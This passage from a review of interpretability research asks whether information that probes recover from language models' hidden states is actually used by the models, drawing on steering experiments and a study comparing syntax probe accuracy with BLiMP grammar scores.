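|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) |

The model's accuracy at naming the task rose only from 18% to 32%, much more slowly than the probe's accuracy at identifying it. In 78 of the 225 cases in the last row, the model gave the correct task a probability of at least one in six, so the correct task was often a serious candidate. In models with 160 and 410 million parameters, probes stayed close to chance throughout training.

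Steering experiments suggest that what kept the model from acting on the information changed during training. At step 8,000, pushing the hidden state towards the correct task fixed 80% of the errors, while pushing it towards the probe's prediction fixed 19%. The later layers could already respond to the right vector, but the probe's prediction seldom provided it. By the end of training, pushing towards the correct task fixed 89% and pushing towards the probe's prediction fixed 64%, compared with 8% for a random push. The model still made most of its errors when nobody intervened.

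These pushes were half as long as the hidden state, which may be enough to force an answer through a path the model doesn't normally use. The layer also changed from one training step to the next. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore don't claim that the unmodified model uses the probe's direction.

The tasks were written in the prompt, so the result may not extend to information that a model has to compute. In another experiment, where objects moved between boxes, probes recovered a box's original contents 54% to 87% of the time but its current contents at most 29%.

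### Syntax probes and grammar tests

If models generally used the information that probes recover, models with better probe scores should perform better on tasks that depend on that information. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for syntax in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other. They then used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, and counted how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

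None of the three probes' accuracies significantly predicted a model's overall BLiMP score. Probe accuracy was significantly related to performance in only one of the 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words like "herself" with their antecedents, and only for two of the probes. Even that could be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between word meanings significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms, which should be unrelated to those similarities.

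Agarwal and colleagues go too far in concluding that probing for syntax doesn't predict grammatical performance at all. For one of the probes, the correlation with the overall score works out to about 0.28, below the roughly 0.35 needed for significance with 32 models. The models' overall scores were also fairly similar, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Their comparison of individual sentences is more informative. In four difficult sets, they checked whether the probe found the one link between words that should decide the pair, for example between a verb and its subject. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. If each were right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would match in

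$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

or 58% of cases. Finding the link with a probe therefore says little about whether the model will choose the right sentence. The models may use a different cue, or use the link in a form that these probes don't measure. Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states, so their results can't distinguish between the two.
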